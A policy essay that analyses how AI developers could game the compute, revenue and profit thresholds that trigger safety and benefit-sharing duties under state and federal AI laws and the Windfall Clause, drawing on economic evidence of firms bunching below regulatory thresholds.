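# How AI Firms Could Manipulate the Measures That Trigger Benefit-Sharing and Safety Obligations

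## What triggers are and what counts as gaming one

Many of the duties that governments place on AI firms, and some that firms take on by choice, begin only when a quantity such as profit, revenue or the computation used to train a model reaches a set value. A trigger is the condition that starts such a duty. The quantity is its measure, and the set value is its threshold. For example, SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, requires a developer to publish a report when releasing a model only if the model was trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

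Some of these duties concern safety: testing, outside audits, and reports of dangerous incidents. Others are forms of benefit-sharing, meaning any arrangement that passes part of the gains from AI to people outside the firm, such as a promise to give away a portion of very large profits. In both cases, the firm that would bear the duty usually also produces the number that triggers it, and has some control over that number. Gaming a trigger means changing the measure to escape the obligation without changing what the obligation targets, whether that is a danger to the public or a pool of money.

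### Why the duties hang on numbers

Nobody can say with much confidence which models are dangerous, and a law that simply told anyone with a dangerous model to take care would leave each developer to judge its own model first. A count of computing operations or a figure from a company's accounts is a rough substitute for danger, but an official can check it, and a firm can work out in advance which rules it faces.

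Thresholds exist partly to spare small firms. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who introduced the federal FRONTIER Act in July 2026, said the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). A yearly audit is a far greater burden for a firm of thirty people than for one of five thousand, and few firms of thirty can afford to train the models that worry legislators. The findings in the New York State Senate text of the amended RAISE Act, that state's counterpart to SB 53, similarly call for care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

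Legislators also want the duty to start before anything has gone wrong. Liability law mostly applies after someone has been harmed, and the harms in these statutes are too serious to wait for. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn of property damage, in a single incident. Mary Edly-Allen, the senator behind Illinois's SB 315, described her law as "putting responsible safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

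Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, suits that purpose because a developer has to plan and pay for it before the model is finished. Under California's statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a developer counts as soon as it begins training if it intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold.

The Windfall Clause, a benefit-sharing contract that researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2020, would have an AI firm promise to donate part of its profit if that profit ever became enormous relative to the world economy. The firm would owe nothing below that threshold, so it might sign while such profits still seem unlikely.

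Every measure here substitutes for something harder to observe, so lawmakers can reasonably disagree about which to use, and they change their minds. New York's original act used compute to define a "large frontier developer", the class with the heaviest duties. The 2026 amendment replaced compute with annual revenue, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. As a result, a firm that trains very large models but has little revenue could drop out of the class.

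### The triggers in December 2026

| Trigger | Measure | Threshold | What it starts | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Training compute; annual revenue, with affiliates | Over 10²⁶ operations; over $500m | Transparency and incident reports; above the revenue threshold, a published safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As California | As California | Much as California | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
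| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As California | Much as California, plus a yearly outside audit of large developers | Law; takes effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Training compute | Over 10²⁵ operations | A presumption of "systemic risk", with duties to test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
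| US FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | Training compute; revenue and AI development spending over 36 months, with affiliates | Over 10²⁶ operations; then over $50m revenue and at least $1bn spending; then over $5bn and at least $10bn | Transparency reports; then a framework and yearly audit; then continuing outside verification | Bill before the House; a revision is under way |
| Windfall Clause | Annual profit | A share of world economic output that the contract fixes | Donation of part of the profit above the threshold | Voluntary proposal; binds only a firm that signs |

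An affiliate of a developer is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is controlled by the same person or company. Under the state laws, a developer's revenue includes the revenue of all its affiliates.

Under those laws, a company that passes the compute threshold is a frontier developer, and one that also passes the revenue threshold is a large frontier developer. In California, every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the Illinois definitions "materially identical" to those of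 the other two states. Of the three states, only Illinois requires an annual audit by an independent third party, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Illinois's audit and framework duties begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the law's disclosure and whistleblower duties, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The federal figures are less settled. They come from the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed as still in committee. Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic co-sponsor, is now rewriting it. She says in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that the new version would give outside evaluators embedded access to the largest laboratories and let the government pause a model. Her article does not give thresholds,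 so the July ones may change.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte has not formally joined the new version and that two rival bills have appeared beside it. What happens to the state triggers depends partly on which bill passes. The July bill would have stopped states from imposing their own new duties on frontier transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists all three state laws as the bill's targets. According to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three current bills overrides stronger state laws. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

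### Firm A

Customers of Firm A, an invented developer, pay $20bn a year to use its models. Of that, $8bn comes through a cloud partner, which sells the models on its own computing service and keeps $2bn. Revenue is what a firm earns from sales before subtracting costs. Firm A's revenue could be $20bn or $18bn, depending on whether its accounts include the partner's share. Its profit, which is what remains after costs, is the same either way, because Firm A either never counts the $2bn or counts it and then subtracts it.

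The biggest cost is chips. Firm A paid $30bn for them and expects them to last five years, so its accounts spread the price over that time, at $6bn a year. Accountants call this writing off the chips. Other costs come to $8bn. In billions of dollars, then:

20 − 2 − 6 − 8 = 4

Firm A makes a profit of $4bn, but profit differs from cash flow. If the firm bought all its chips in one year, it paid out $20bn more than it took in that year, while its accounts still showed a $4bn profit.

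These are consolidated figures, which treat a parent and the companies it controls as one firm and exclude transactions between them. If one Firm A subsidiary pays another $1bn for a software licence, the seller's revenue rises by $1bn but the group's does not change.

Firm A spent $2bn, $3bn and $6bn on AI development over the last three years, $11bn in all. The latest $6bn is already included in the costs above. Its newest model took 0.9×10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) in the main training run and another 0.3×10²⁶ in later training, which refines how the model uses what it has learned, for a total of 1.2×10²⁶. A FLOP is essentially one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would need nearly four months to reach 10²⁶.

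Firm A counts as a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, but only because the law adds later training to the main run. Its training compute is twelve times the European threshold. Its three-year spending exceeds the threshold for the top tier of the July FRONTIER Act by $1bn, and its revenue for the latest year alone meets that tier's revenue requirement. Its profit is less than 0.01% of world output, far too little to count as a windfall.

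Firm A would have to lose more than 97% of its sales to get under California's revenue threshold, and no firm would do that to avoid writing a safety framework. It could more plausibly get under the compute threshold by cutting its compute by a sixth, or under the spending threshold by cutting its development spending by a little over an eleventh.

### Gaming and its neighbours

Suppose Firm A planned its next model at the same scale, but a regulator learns that the model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, or that the firm's profit has disappeared. Either result could have several quite different causes, which call for different responses.

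The firm might have done all the training and left part of it off the form. It reports 0.9×10²⁶ operations, but the true total is 1.2×10²⁶ because the statute also counts later fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). If it did this knowingly, it committed fraud. A better-drafted threshold would not help much, because the firm misreported its compute without changing the amount it used. Someone has to be able to inspect the records, and the penalty has to be large enough to matter to the firm. SB 53's civil penalties are at most $1m per violation, one four-thousandth of Firm A's annual profit.

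A firm can lawfully change its reported profit by choosing a different accounting method, without lying or changing its business. Firm A writes its chips off over five years. Suppose it decides, before the first year's accounts, that three years is more realistic, which is defensible because the hardware ages quickly. The yearly charge rises from $6bn to $10bn, and profit falls from $4bn to zero. In years four and five, when the chips are fully written off, profit rises to $10bn a year. Total profit over the five years is $20bn under either method, but a benefit-sharing promise based only on the first three years' profit would pay nothing under the three-year method.

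Whether that choice is gaming depends on why the firm made it. Three years may be an honest estimate, but if the managers privately expect five and write down three, they are misreporting. Drafters can remove some of these choices. The FRONTIER Act's spending measure applies "without regard to whether such amounts are expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized", so the measure is the same whether a firm books a cost at once or spreads it over years.

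Firm A could also change what it does solely to stay below the threshold. Suppose it cuts later training from 0.3×10²⁶ to 0.09×10²⁶ operations, for a total of 0.99×10²⁶, and recovers the lost ability by having the model compute for longer on each question. SB 53 counts operations in training, so it doesn't count that extra work. Firm A's report is accurate and the training run did shrink, but the released model can do whatever the more heavily trained one could have done, including dangerous things. This is plainly gaming. It also makes every answer slower and more expensive, so a firm would do it only if escaping the duty were worth more than that.

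If Firm A instead makes the same cut without compensating for it, the count is again 0.99×10²⁶, but the model is weaker. If the missing training would have enabled the model to help someone build a biological weapon, the public is safer, and the law has served its purpose even if Firm A only wanted to avoid paperwork. A regulator cannot tell the two cases apart by motive, because in both the firm wants to stay under the threshold. They differ in what the model can do, which only tests of the model would reveal. Many real decisions would probably fall between the two cases, with the firm recovering only part of the lost ability by other means.

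Benefit-sharing has a messier version of this. If Firm A lowers its prices and gives up $3bn on the same volume of sales, its profit drops to $1bn and its customers keep the $3bn. Some of the gain has left the firm, as benefit-sharing intends, but it has gone to buyers of AI services, who are not necessarily the people the scheme was meant to help. If Firm A instead shifted the $3bn to an affiliate with the same owners, the profit on its own books would fall just as far, but nobody outside would gain anything.

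A measure can also become outdated even if no one games it. Only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. A threshold that once covered only frontier models would by then cover many ordinary ones.

The opposite failure, in which a capable model falls below the threshold, should worry safety advocates more. As training methods improve, developers can get the same ability from fewer operations, so a model that would once have needed 2×10²⁶ can fall below the threshold through ordinary progress. To an outsider, that could look like evasion. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly anticipates the problem in its findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, "may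 pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future.

Outdated measures can be revised, but the laws differ in how much revision they allow. California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and may recommend changes in either direction. The July FRONTIER Act requires a review at least every two years, but the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge may raise the thresholds but not lower them. The Under Secretary could therefore exempt developers whose models had turned out to be harmless, while covering a dangerous model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations would take a new act of Congress.

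## How firms behave near a regulatory threshold

A developer with revenue of $505m could get under California's $500m threshold by turning away a few customers. Firms just above a threshold have the most to gain from gaming it, because they need the smallest reduction to get below it. How much they gain depends on how their obligations change at the threshold.

### Notches and kinks

A threshold is a notch if crossing it triggers the whole obligation at once, and a kink if the higher rate applies only to the amount above it. For example, two hypothetical benefit-sharing schemes might both charge 10% once a firm's yearly profit exceeds $1bn. The kinked scheme would charge 10% of the profit above $1bn, while the notched scheme would charge 10% of the firm's entire profit.

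| Profit before payment | Kept under the kink | Kept under the notch |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000m | $1,000m | $1,000m |
| $1,010m | $1,009m | $909m |
| $1,100m | $1,090m | $990m |
| $1,200m | $1,180m | $1,080m |

Under the notch, a firm at the threshold that earns an extra $10m ends up $91m poorer. It has to earn about $1,111m before it keeps $1,000m again. Economists call the range between the threshold and that point dominated, because a firm inside it would be better off at the threshold. For a rate *t* and a threshold *z*, the width of the range is *z* × *t* / (1 − *t*), which is about $111m here. The kink has no such range, since a firm that earns more always keeps more.

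Most safety duties, such as writing a safety framework, are notches because they apply in full once a developer crosses the threshold. The Windfall Clause is a kink because it would take a share only of the profit above its threshold.

Suppose California's extra duties for large developers apply above $500m in revenue and cost $5m a year, and each dollar of revenue brings in 20 cents of profit. A developer with revenue of $510m can avoid the duties by turning away $10m of sales, which loses $2m of profit but saves $5m. At $525m the lost profit equals the cost of the duties, and above that complying is cheaper. In general, a firm stays below the threshold when the duties would cost more than its distance above the threshold multiplied by the cost of lowering the measure by one unit.

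The break-even point depends heavily on that unit cost. It would rise from $525m to $1bn if the developer could move revenue off its books for 1 cent per dollar instead of turning customers away. A kink doesn't prevent cheap shifting either, because it removes only the extra reward for landing just below the threshold. Under the kinked 10% scheme, a firm that can move profit elsewhere for 2 cents per dollar saves 8 cents on every dollar it moves, however far above the threshold it is.

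### How economists detect it

Economists can rarely observe a firm deciding to stay small, so they look for the effect of many such decisions on the distribution of reported sizes. They count the firms or taxpayers in each narrow size band and fit a smooth curve through the bands well away from the threshold. The curve estimates how many firms each band near the threshold would hold if the threshold did not exist. An excess over that estimate just below the threshold is called bunching. If the threshold is a notch, there should also be fewer firms than estimated just above it, in the dominated range.

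Kinks produce fairly little bunching. In *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, Saez (2010) examined US tax returns and found clear bunching at the first kink of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers, but only among the self-employed. A simple model of tax evasion could explain this. He also found bunching where income tax first becomes payable, but none at any other kink.

Pakistan's income tax had notches, meaning that a person who entered a higher bracket paid the higher rate on all their income. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) used the records of everyone who filed between 2006 and 2008. They found that the reported incomes of the self-employed bunched sharply below every notch and were scarce above it, with smaller effects among wage earners. A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a schedule with kinks, where the higher rate applied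 only to income above the threshold. The bunching at the old notches disappeared, and there was no statistically significant bunching at the new kinks.

Even at notches, about 90% of wage earners and 50 to 80% of the self-employed in the dominated ranges stayed there, although a slightly lower income would have left them with more money. People with less experience of filing tax returns were more likely to make this mistake. Kleven and Waseem estimate that without this inertia, bunching would have been ten times larger among wage earners and two to five times larger among the self-employed.

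The method needs many firms near the threshold. Suppose there are only eight AI developers near it, and without gaming each is as likely to be below it as above. Six or more of the eight will be below by chance about one time in seven. A real effect could also go unnoticed, since one developer that games the measure to stay below the threshold might turn a four–four split into five–three, which would not stand out. Eight points are also too few to fit a smooth curve that reliably estimates how many firms would have been in each band without gaming.

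Economists face this last problem even when they have plenty of data. *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* (Blomquist, Newey and colleagues, 2017) proves that economists can't infer how strongly people respond to a tax from the size of a pile unless they assume something about how incomes would otherwise be distributed. A big pile could mean that many people moved a short way or that a few moved a long way. Researchers with data on thousands of firms can at least test their assumptions, for example by checking whether the pile moves when the threshold does.

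### Smaller firms or smaller numbers

French firms that reach 50 employees must set up a works council (an elected body that represents staff), create a health and safety committee and adopt a scheme for sharing profits with employees. The threshold therefore triggers both safety and benefit-sharing obligations.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, used the tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 to study the duties that begin at 50 employees. Many firms had 49 employees and far fewer had 50. Twelve per cent of firms had exactly 49 employees two years running, against 4% at 47 and 2% at 52. From the shape of the distribution, they estimated that firms that would otherwise have had between 50 and 58 employees were staying at 49, and that the duties cost firms above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour.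 They put the loss to the French economy at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

All of this assumes that the headcount on the tax form is accurate. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, rebuilt each firm's headcount from social security records, in which the employer lists every worker and the dates of every job. They used the tax form's definition, an average of the headcounts at the end of each quarter, and found no cluster of firms at 49 employees.

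Firms with 50 employees were unusually likely to leave exactly one out of their count, firms with 51 to leave out exactly two, and so on past 70. These omissions all brought the count to 49, which honest miscounting would not do so often. Overcounts showed no such pattern.

Garicano and his co-authors had considered whether firms were lying about their headcount and thought it unlikely to matter much. Employers who lie to the tax authorities risk heavy fines and even prison, and in 2009 France employed 2,190 inspectors to check on firms. But the headcount on the tax form does not generally affect how much tax a firm owes, so an error there costs it nothing, and the inspectors were looking for undeclared workers rather than checking the reported headcount. Garicano and his co-authors also found a drop at 50 in payroll data, though a less distinct one, and their estimate of the cost hardly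 changed. They also point to a jump in investment per worker near the threshold, which suggests that firms were buying machines instead of hiring. However, a firm that reports its investment truthfully but understates its headcount by two would also show a jump. The stepped errors are hard to explain unless many of the firms reporting 49 workers were larger.

Under-reporting helped firms avoid obligations because, in practice, these depended on the headcount declared on tax forms, the only figure outsiders could look up. The law bases the works council duty on a monthly full-time-equivalent headcount, which employers did not have to declare and unions could not calculate without seeing the contracts. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues, 2022), the share of firms with a works council rises from about 25% to 60% when the declared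 headcount passes 49, but barely changes when the true full-time equivalent does. Profit-sharing payments follow the same pattern.

The firms that under-reported kept growing about as fast as comparable firms that did not. This is reassuring about jobs, and it means estimates of the threshold's economic cost that assume full compliance are probably too high. But the employees of a firm with 55 people went without the representation and share of profits to which they were legally entitled.

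### What firms give up, and which measure they move

Small European companies also manage their size to keep competitors from reading their accounts. In most of Europe, even private companies must publish some financial information, and medium-sized ones must publish more than small ones. This often includes an income statement, which sets out sales, costs and profit. A company usually becomes medium-sized when it exceeds two of three thresholds, for total assets, sales and headcount, in two consecutive years.

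*Size management by European private firms to minimize proprietary costs of disclosure* (Bernard, Burgstahler and Kaya, 2018) uses 503,666 observations within 2% of these thresholds, from 12 countries between 2003 and 2011. Governments raised the thresholds several times in those years, so the researchers could test whether firms clustered because of them. When the British threshold for assets rose from £2.8m to £3.26m, the cluster moved to the new threshold, and the number of firms around £2.8m was no longer unusual.

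By one estimate, at least 8% of the firms that would have been just above an assets threshold got below it to avoid publishing an income statement, and about 4% did so to avoid an audit. The rate is probably higher among firms with a reason to shrink. About two-thirds of the companies just above the threshold were still exempt, presumably because they were small on the other measures, so they had nothing to gain by shrinking. Excluding them raises the 8% to at least 24%.

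The average firm that managed its assets downward cut them by about 6.5%. A firm can make a cut of that size without sacrificing growth or changing its business. Bernard and colleagues give the example of a British company with assets of £2,982,000. It sells £182,000 of unpaid customer invoices to a finance company at a discount of 3 to 4%, uses the cash to pay off debts, and drops to the threshold. The discount costs it between £5,460 and £7,280, or 7 to 9% of a typical year's income for a British firm of that size, so a company willing to pay that much must expect disclosure to harm it.

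Managing headcount or sales is usually more expensive. British employers paid a premium of about 40% for overtime, and German firms paid two to three times as much for an agency worker as for an employee. Delaying sales annoys customers and only postpones the problem. A firm can also split in two, which lowers all three measures, but then it has to run two sets of accounts and two payrolls.

Firms near a threshold managed different measures in different countries. Cost alone does not explain this, because it would lead firms everywhere to manage assets most. British firms did manage assets and hardly touched sales or headcount, but German firms managed both headcount and assets, and Spanish firms managed sales, with weaker evidence for assets. In Italy, where crossing the threshold added little, there was no sign that firms managed assets. The data do not allow a fair ranking of European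 countries, because small firms in some countries need not publish their sales or headcount, so a firm that gets under the threshold can disappear from the records.

Firms also avoided some duties more than others. There was little evidence of avoidance where the extra duty was a cash flow statement. Avoidance of income statements appeared only from 2007, when a European directive put company filings online and competitors no longer had to visit a local registry to read them. The wording of the disclosure duty had not changed, but complying with it had become a greater disadvantage. Firms avoided audits, which had always cost money, both before and after 2007. The frameworks that California requires from large developers are also public, so a developer that fears its rivals will learn something from them has a similar reason to stay small.

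### One reading a year

Some banks are so large and entangled with others that their collapse could damage the whole financial system. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, calls them global systemically important banks, or G-SIBs, and expects them to fund more of their business with capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Naylor et al. (2024) explain that each bank reports 13 indicators of its activity, which supervisors combine into a score that determines the bank's bucket. Moving up a bucket raises the capital requirement by between 0.5% and 1% of risk-weighted assets, a total that counts riskier loans more heavily. A bank with $1tn of those assets therefore needs at least $5bn more capital if its score is just above the edge of a bucket than if it is just below.

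Banks report only their year-end position, so they can reduce short-term lending and derivatives in December and rebuild them in January, a practice known as window dressing. Researchers estimated quarterly scores for the European Union's global systemically important banks (G-SIBs) and found that the scores fell systematically at year-end. Investment Executive reported that some banks lowered their capital requirements this way, and that a few seem to have stayed off the G-SIB list in some years.

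Markets are usually quiet in December, so a year-end fall alone is weak evidence of manipulation. *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest* (Behn, Mangiante and colleagues, 2022) found larger falls at banks that had more to gain from a lower score and at banks whose balance sheets were easier to adjust. A seasonal lull would not obviously produce that pattern. Basel Committee research attributes around half of the year-end contractions it examined to window dressing, according to FX Markets' *Basel Committee prepares crackdown on bank ‘window dressing’*.

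The Financial Services Forum, whose members are the American G-SIBs, disagrees. It examined US data from 2018 to 2023 and found no clear evidence that its members systematically window dress. The Forum is not neutral, because a stricter measure would cost its members money, but American banks may well behave differently from European ones. If the committee is right to attribute half of the contraction to window dressing, the other half still has some innocent explanation.

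Because the scores are relative, when one bank shrinks its indicators, the scores of the others rise. A bank that behaves the same way all year can end up with a higher requirement because its rivals window-dressed. SUERF, a European forum for research on money and finance, points out that window dressing by competitors therefore gives a bank more reason to do the same.

Averages make this kind of gaming harder. Suppose a bank's activity stands at 100 for 360 days and at 80 for the last five. A reading on 31 December gives 80, while a daily average gives 99.7. To bring the daily average down to 80, the bank would have to run a smaller business all year, which would make it less important to the financial system. An average of the four quarter-ends is a poor compromise. It gives 95 if the bank shrinks only at the end of December, but 80 if it shrinks for a few days at the end of every quarter.

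Annual revenue and spending are totals over a period, so an AI firm cannot reduce them for just one day. It can delay a sale from December to January, but such shifts matter less when the period is longer. The July FRONTIER Act adds up 36 months of spending, so moving a payment into or out of that period changes the total only slightly. A capability test is more like the banks' year-end report, because it measures a model at one point in time.

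Averaging revenue over a long window understates the current size of a fast-growing firm. A developer with revenues of $100m, $300m and $900m in successive years has a three-year average of $433m. If the threshold were $500m on that average, the developer would still count as small, even though its latest annual revenue was nearly twice the limit.

### What carries over to AI developers

Rapid growth should make revenue thresholds harder to game than the European evidence suggests. In the earlier example, where the duties cost $5m, the developer had a reason to hold back sales only if its revenue would otherwise fall between $500m and $525m. If its annual revenue triples every year, it passes through that range in about 16 days, and staying below the threshold would mean abandoning the growth that its investors are paying for. A developer whose sales have levelled off near $500m would give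 up much less growth by staying below, which makes it more like a French firm with 49 employees.

Developers choose how much training compute to use for each new model, so a company can double in size every year and still plan each training run to finish at 0.99×10²⁶ operations, just below a 10²⁶ threshold. Competition may still lead it to exceed the threshold if extra training would make a better product than other methods could.

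Inertia will probably protect AI triggers less than it protected Pakistan's tax revenue. The taxpayers who stayed just above a threshold, where reporting less income would have left them with more after tax, tended to be inexperienced filers, whereas a company that spends billions on training has lawyers whose job is to study such rules. Each case of avoidance also matters more when there are few firms. If 8% of small European companies avoid publishing an income statement, the rest still publish theirs, but if one of eight frontier developers escapes its safety duties, the public loses sight of an eighth of the industry, and perhaps of its most dangerous model.

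Public scrutiny protects some measures better than others. Investors, lenders and journalists all watch a large developer's revenue, and a developer that misreported it would have to fool all of them. Far fewer outsiders can check how many operations went into a model. A regulator that has to rely on the developer's announced total is in much the same position as the French unions.

A regulator cannot detect bunching just below a threshold among only eight firms, but it can compare two records of the same quantity, as Askenazy and his co-authors did. This works even for a single firm. Suppose Firm A declares 0.9×10²⁶ operations, but the logs from its data centre show 10,000 chips each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for 139 days, a total of 1.2×10²⁶. Firm A might reply that a month of this went to other models, and the regulator could then ask to see the records of those jobs.

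## Profit: timing, classification and reinvestment

Profit depends on accounting judgments, such as how long a firm's chips will last and which spending belongs to this year, so two honest accountants could reach different totals from the same receipts. A regulator that doubts a developer's compute figure can ask for the data-centre logs, but there is no equivalent record for profit. Diniz Magalhães and De Lillo write in *The Return of Windfall Taxation* that profits are not "an observable physical manifestation of a natural phenomenon". A duty that starts at some level of profit therefore needs a definition of profit, and the usual definitions can give figures that differ by billions of dollars for the same firm in the same quarter.

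### One firm, several profits

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an extreme example in November 2026. Its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) updated the paperwork for selling its shares to the public and added results for July to September. Rijo (2026) reports revenue of $16,956m in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

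Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business. By that measure Anthropic lost $567m, after making $974m in the previous quarter. The company mainly blamed $5.0bn of computing rented at short notice, which costs more than computing under its long contracts, and $2.0bn of charges for matching its employees' donations to charity.

Companies also publish adjusted figures that leave out costs they consider unrepresentative. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic had an operating margin of 15% excluding stock pay and the charitable charges. That margin amounts to a profit of about $2.5bn.

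Net profit includes everything else, such as interest, tax and changes in the value of what the firm owes. About $21.9bn of Anthropic's $23.3bn net loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rise in value, so does the lender's claim, and the company records the increase as a loss even though it pays out no money.

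Anthropic's net loss was so large because investors had come to value the company far more highly, presumably because they expected large profits later. A benefit-sharing trigger based on net profit would therefore have put the firm furthest from paying just as a windfall began to look more likely. The effect stops once the notes convert into shares, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers them effectively converted and calls the company profitable. In *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, capefearadvisors reports a similar gap at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, with an operating loss of $20.92bn and a net loss of $60.4bn, and attributes it to the same kind of revaluation.

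Profit can also be defined as operating cash flow, which is the money that comes in from customers minus the money spent running the business, before any purchases of long-lived equipment. Sacra puts Anthropic's operating cash flow at $6.6bn for the first nine months of 2026, when it had an operating loss of $1.26bn and a net loss of $104bn. Under a contract to share any profit from those nine months, Anthropic would have owed money if the contract defined profit as operating cash flow, but nothing if it used operating income or net income.

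Taxable profit depends on when the tax code lets a firm deduct its costs. Many codes let a firm deduct the price of equipment faster than the equipment wears out, sometimes all at once. Firm A, the invented developer from earlier, makes a profit of $4bn a year, or $10bn before the cost of its chips. If the tax code lets it deduct the chips' full $30bn price in the first year, it has a taxable loss of $20bn. If it can also carry that loss forward in full, it has no taxable profit in the next two years either. Under a contract that used the tax authority's definition of profit, a firm making $4bn a year would count as having earned nothing for three years.

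Some taxes apply only to excess profit, meaning profit above a baseline that the law treats as normal. Diniz Magalhães and De Lillo find no single definition of excess profit in law or economics, and think drawing the line will always involve political compromise. Suppose the baseline is a 10% return on the $30bn that Firm A's owners have invested. Normal profit is then $3bn and the excess is $1bn. At 15%, normal profit would be $4.5bn and Firm A would have no excess.

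A firm can manipulate the baseline as well as the profit. If Firm A raises another $10bn from shareholders and leaves it in a bank at 4% interest, its profit rises to $4.4bn, but its normal profit at 10% rises to $4bn. Its excess profit therefore falls from $1bn to $0.4bn. If the baseline is instead the firm's average profit in earlier years, managers who expect the tax have a reason to report more profit in those years.

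Windfall can also have a narrower meaning, which is a gain from events outside the firm's control. In Diniz Magalhães and De Lillo's example, an oil company may make unusually high profit by taking risks to find a new deposit, but only the extra money from a sudden rise in the oil price is an unexpected bonus. An AI developer that spent years and hundreds of billions of dollars trying to build a very profitable model could argue that none of its profit was a windfall in this sense.

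### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) avoids that argument because its formula includes neither luck nor effort. It proposes a schedule that works like an income tax, with brackets based on a firm's profit as a share of world output. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120tn.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | In dollars | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm donates |
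|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120bn | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120bn to $1.2tn | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2tn to $12tn | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12tn | 50% |

Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue was running at $80bn a year in October 2026. Even if all of that had been profit, the company would have owed nothing.

O'Keefe and colleagues give an example set in 2060, in which they assume that world output is $268tn and a signatory makes $5tn in profit, both in 2010 dollars. The firm owes nothing on the first $268bn, 1% of the next $2,412bn ($24.12bn), and 20% of the remaining $2,320bn ($464bn). The total is $488.12bn, a little under 10% of its profit.

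Signing the clause costs a firm much less than honouring it. If a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching those profits by 2060 and then owed the same sum every year forever, the expected cost in 2019 would be about $649m, discounting future payments at 10% a year. The low expected cost makes the clause easier to sign, but it also means that a firm negotiates the definition of profit when little seems to depend on it. The firm has its strongest reason to look for loopholes decades later, when the wording is fixed.

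The 2019 paper does not specify whether profit means operating, net or taxable profit. It describes the firm as pledging a rising percentage of "marginal revenue", although the schedule applies to profit. The design is meant partly to let anyone easily tell whether a signatory has met its obligations. Net profit in audited accounts would meet that aim best, but it includes the revaluation of convertible notes. A definition that removed such items would track a firm's gains more closely, but the firm's lawyers could dispute more of the calculation.

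O'Keefe and colleagues worry about evasion and list "strategic accounting practices" among the lawful ways to avoid the clause. They think careful drafting could reduce the problem but not eliminate it. Their schedule should help because it has kinks but no notches. It also starts at a rate of 1%, so a firm's first payments would be small. A signatory with a profit of $220bn would owe $1bn, so a dispute over what counts as profit would probably arise before hundreds of billions of dollars were at stake.

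The rising rates also give the firm a reason to remove profit from its accounts once it reaches the higher brackets. If removing a dollar of profit costs 2 cents, as in the earlier example, the firm loses a net 1 cent per dollar in the 1% bracket but saves 18 cents in the 20% bracket and 48 cents in the 50% bracket.

A firm can also save a great deal by moving profit between years, without reducing the total. Suppose the signatory in the 2060 example spreads its $5tn evenly over two years, and world output stays the same. It then earns $2.5tn a year, which is below the 20% bracket, and owes 1% of $2,232bn each year. It pays $44.64bn over the two years, less than a tenth of what it would owe if it earned the full $5tn in one year. No firm could postpone $2.5tn with a single accounting choice, but every $100bn that it moves from a year in the 20% bracket to a year in the 1% bracket saves it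 $19bn.

A contract could apply the schedule to two years' profit at a time, with brackets twice as wide. Spreading profit across those two years would then not reduce what the firm owes. However, a firm that earned all its profit in one year would also pay only $44.64bn, so the rates would have to be higher to raise the same amount.

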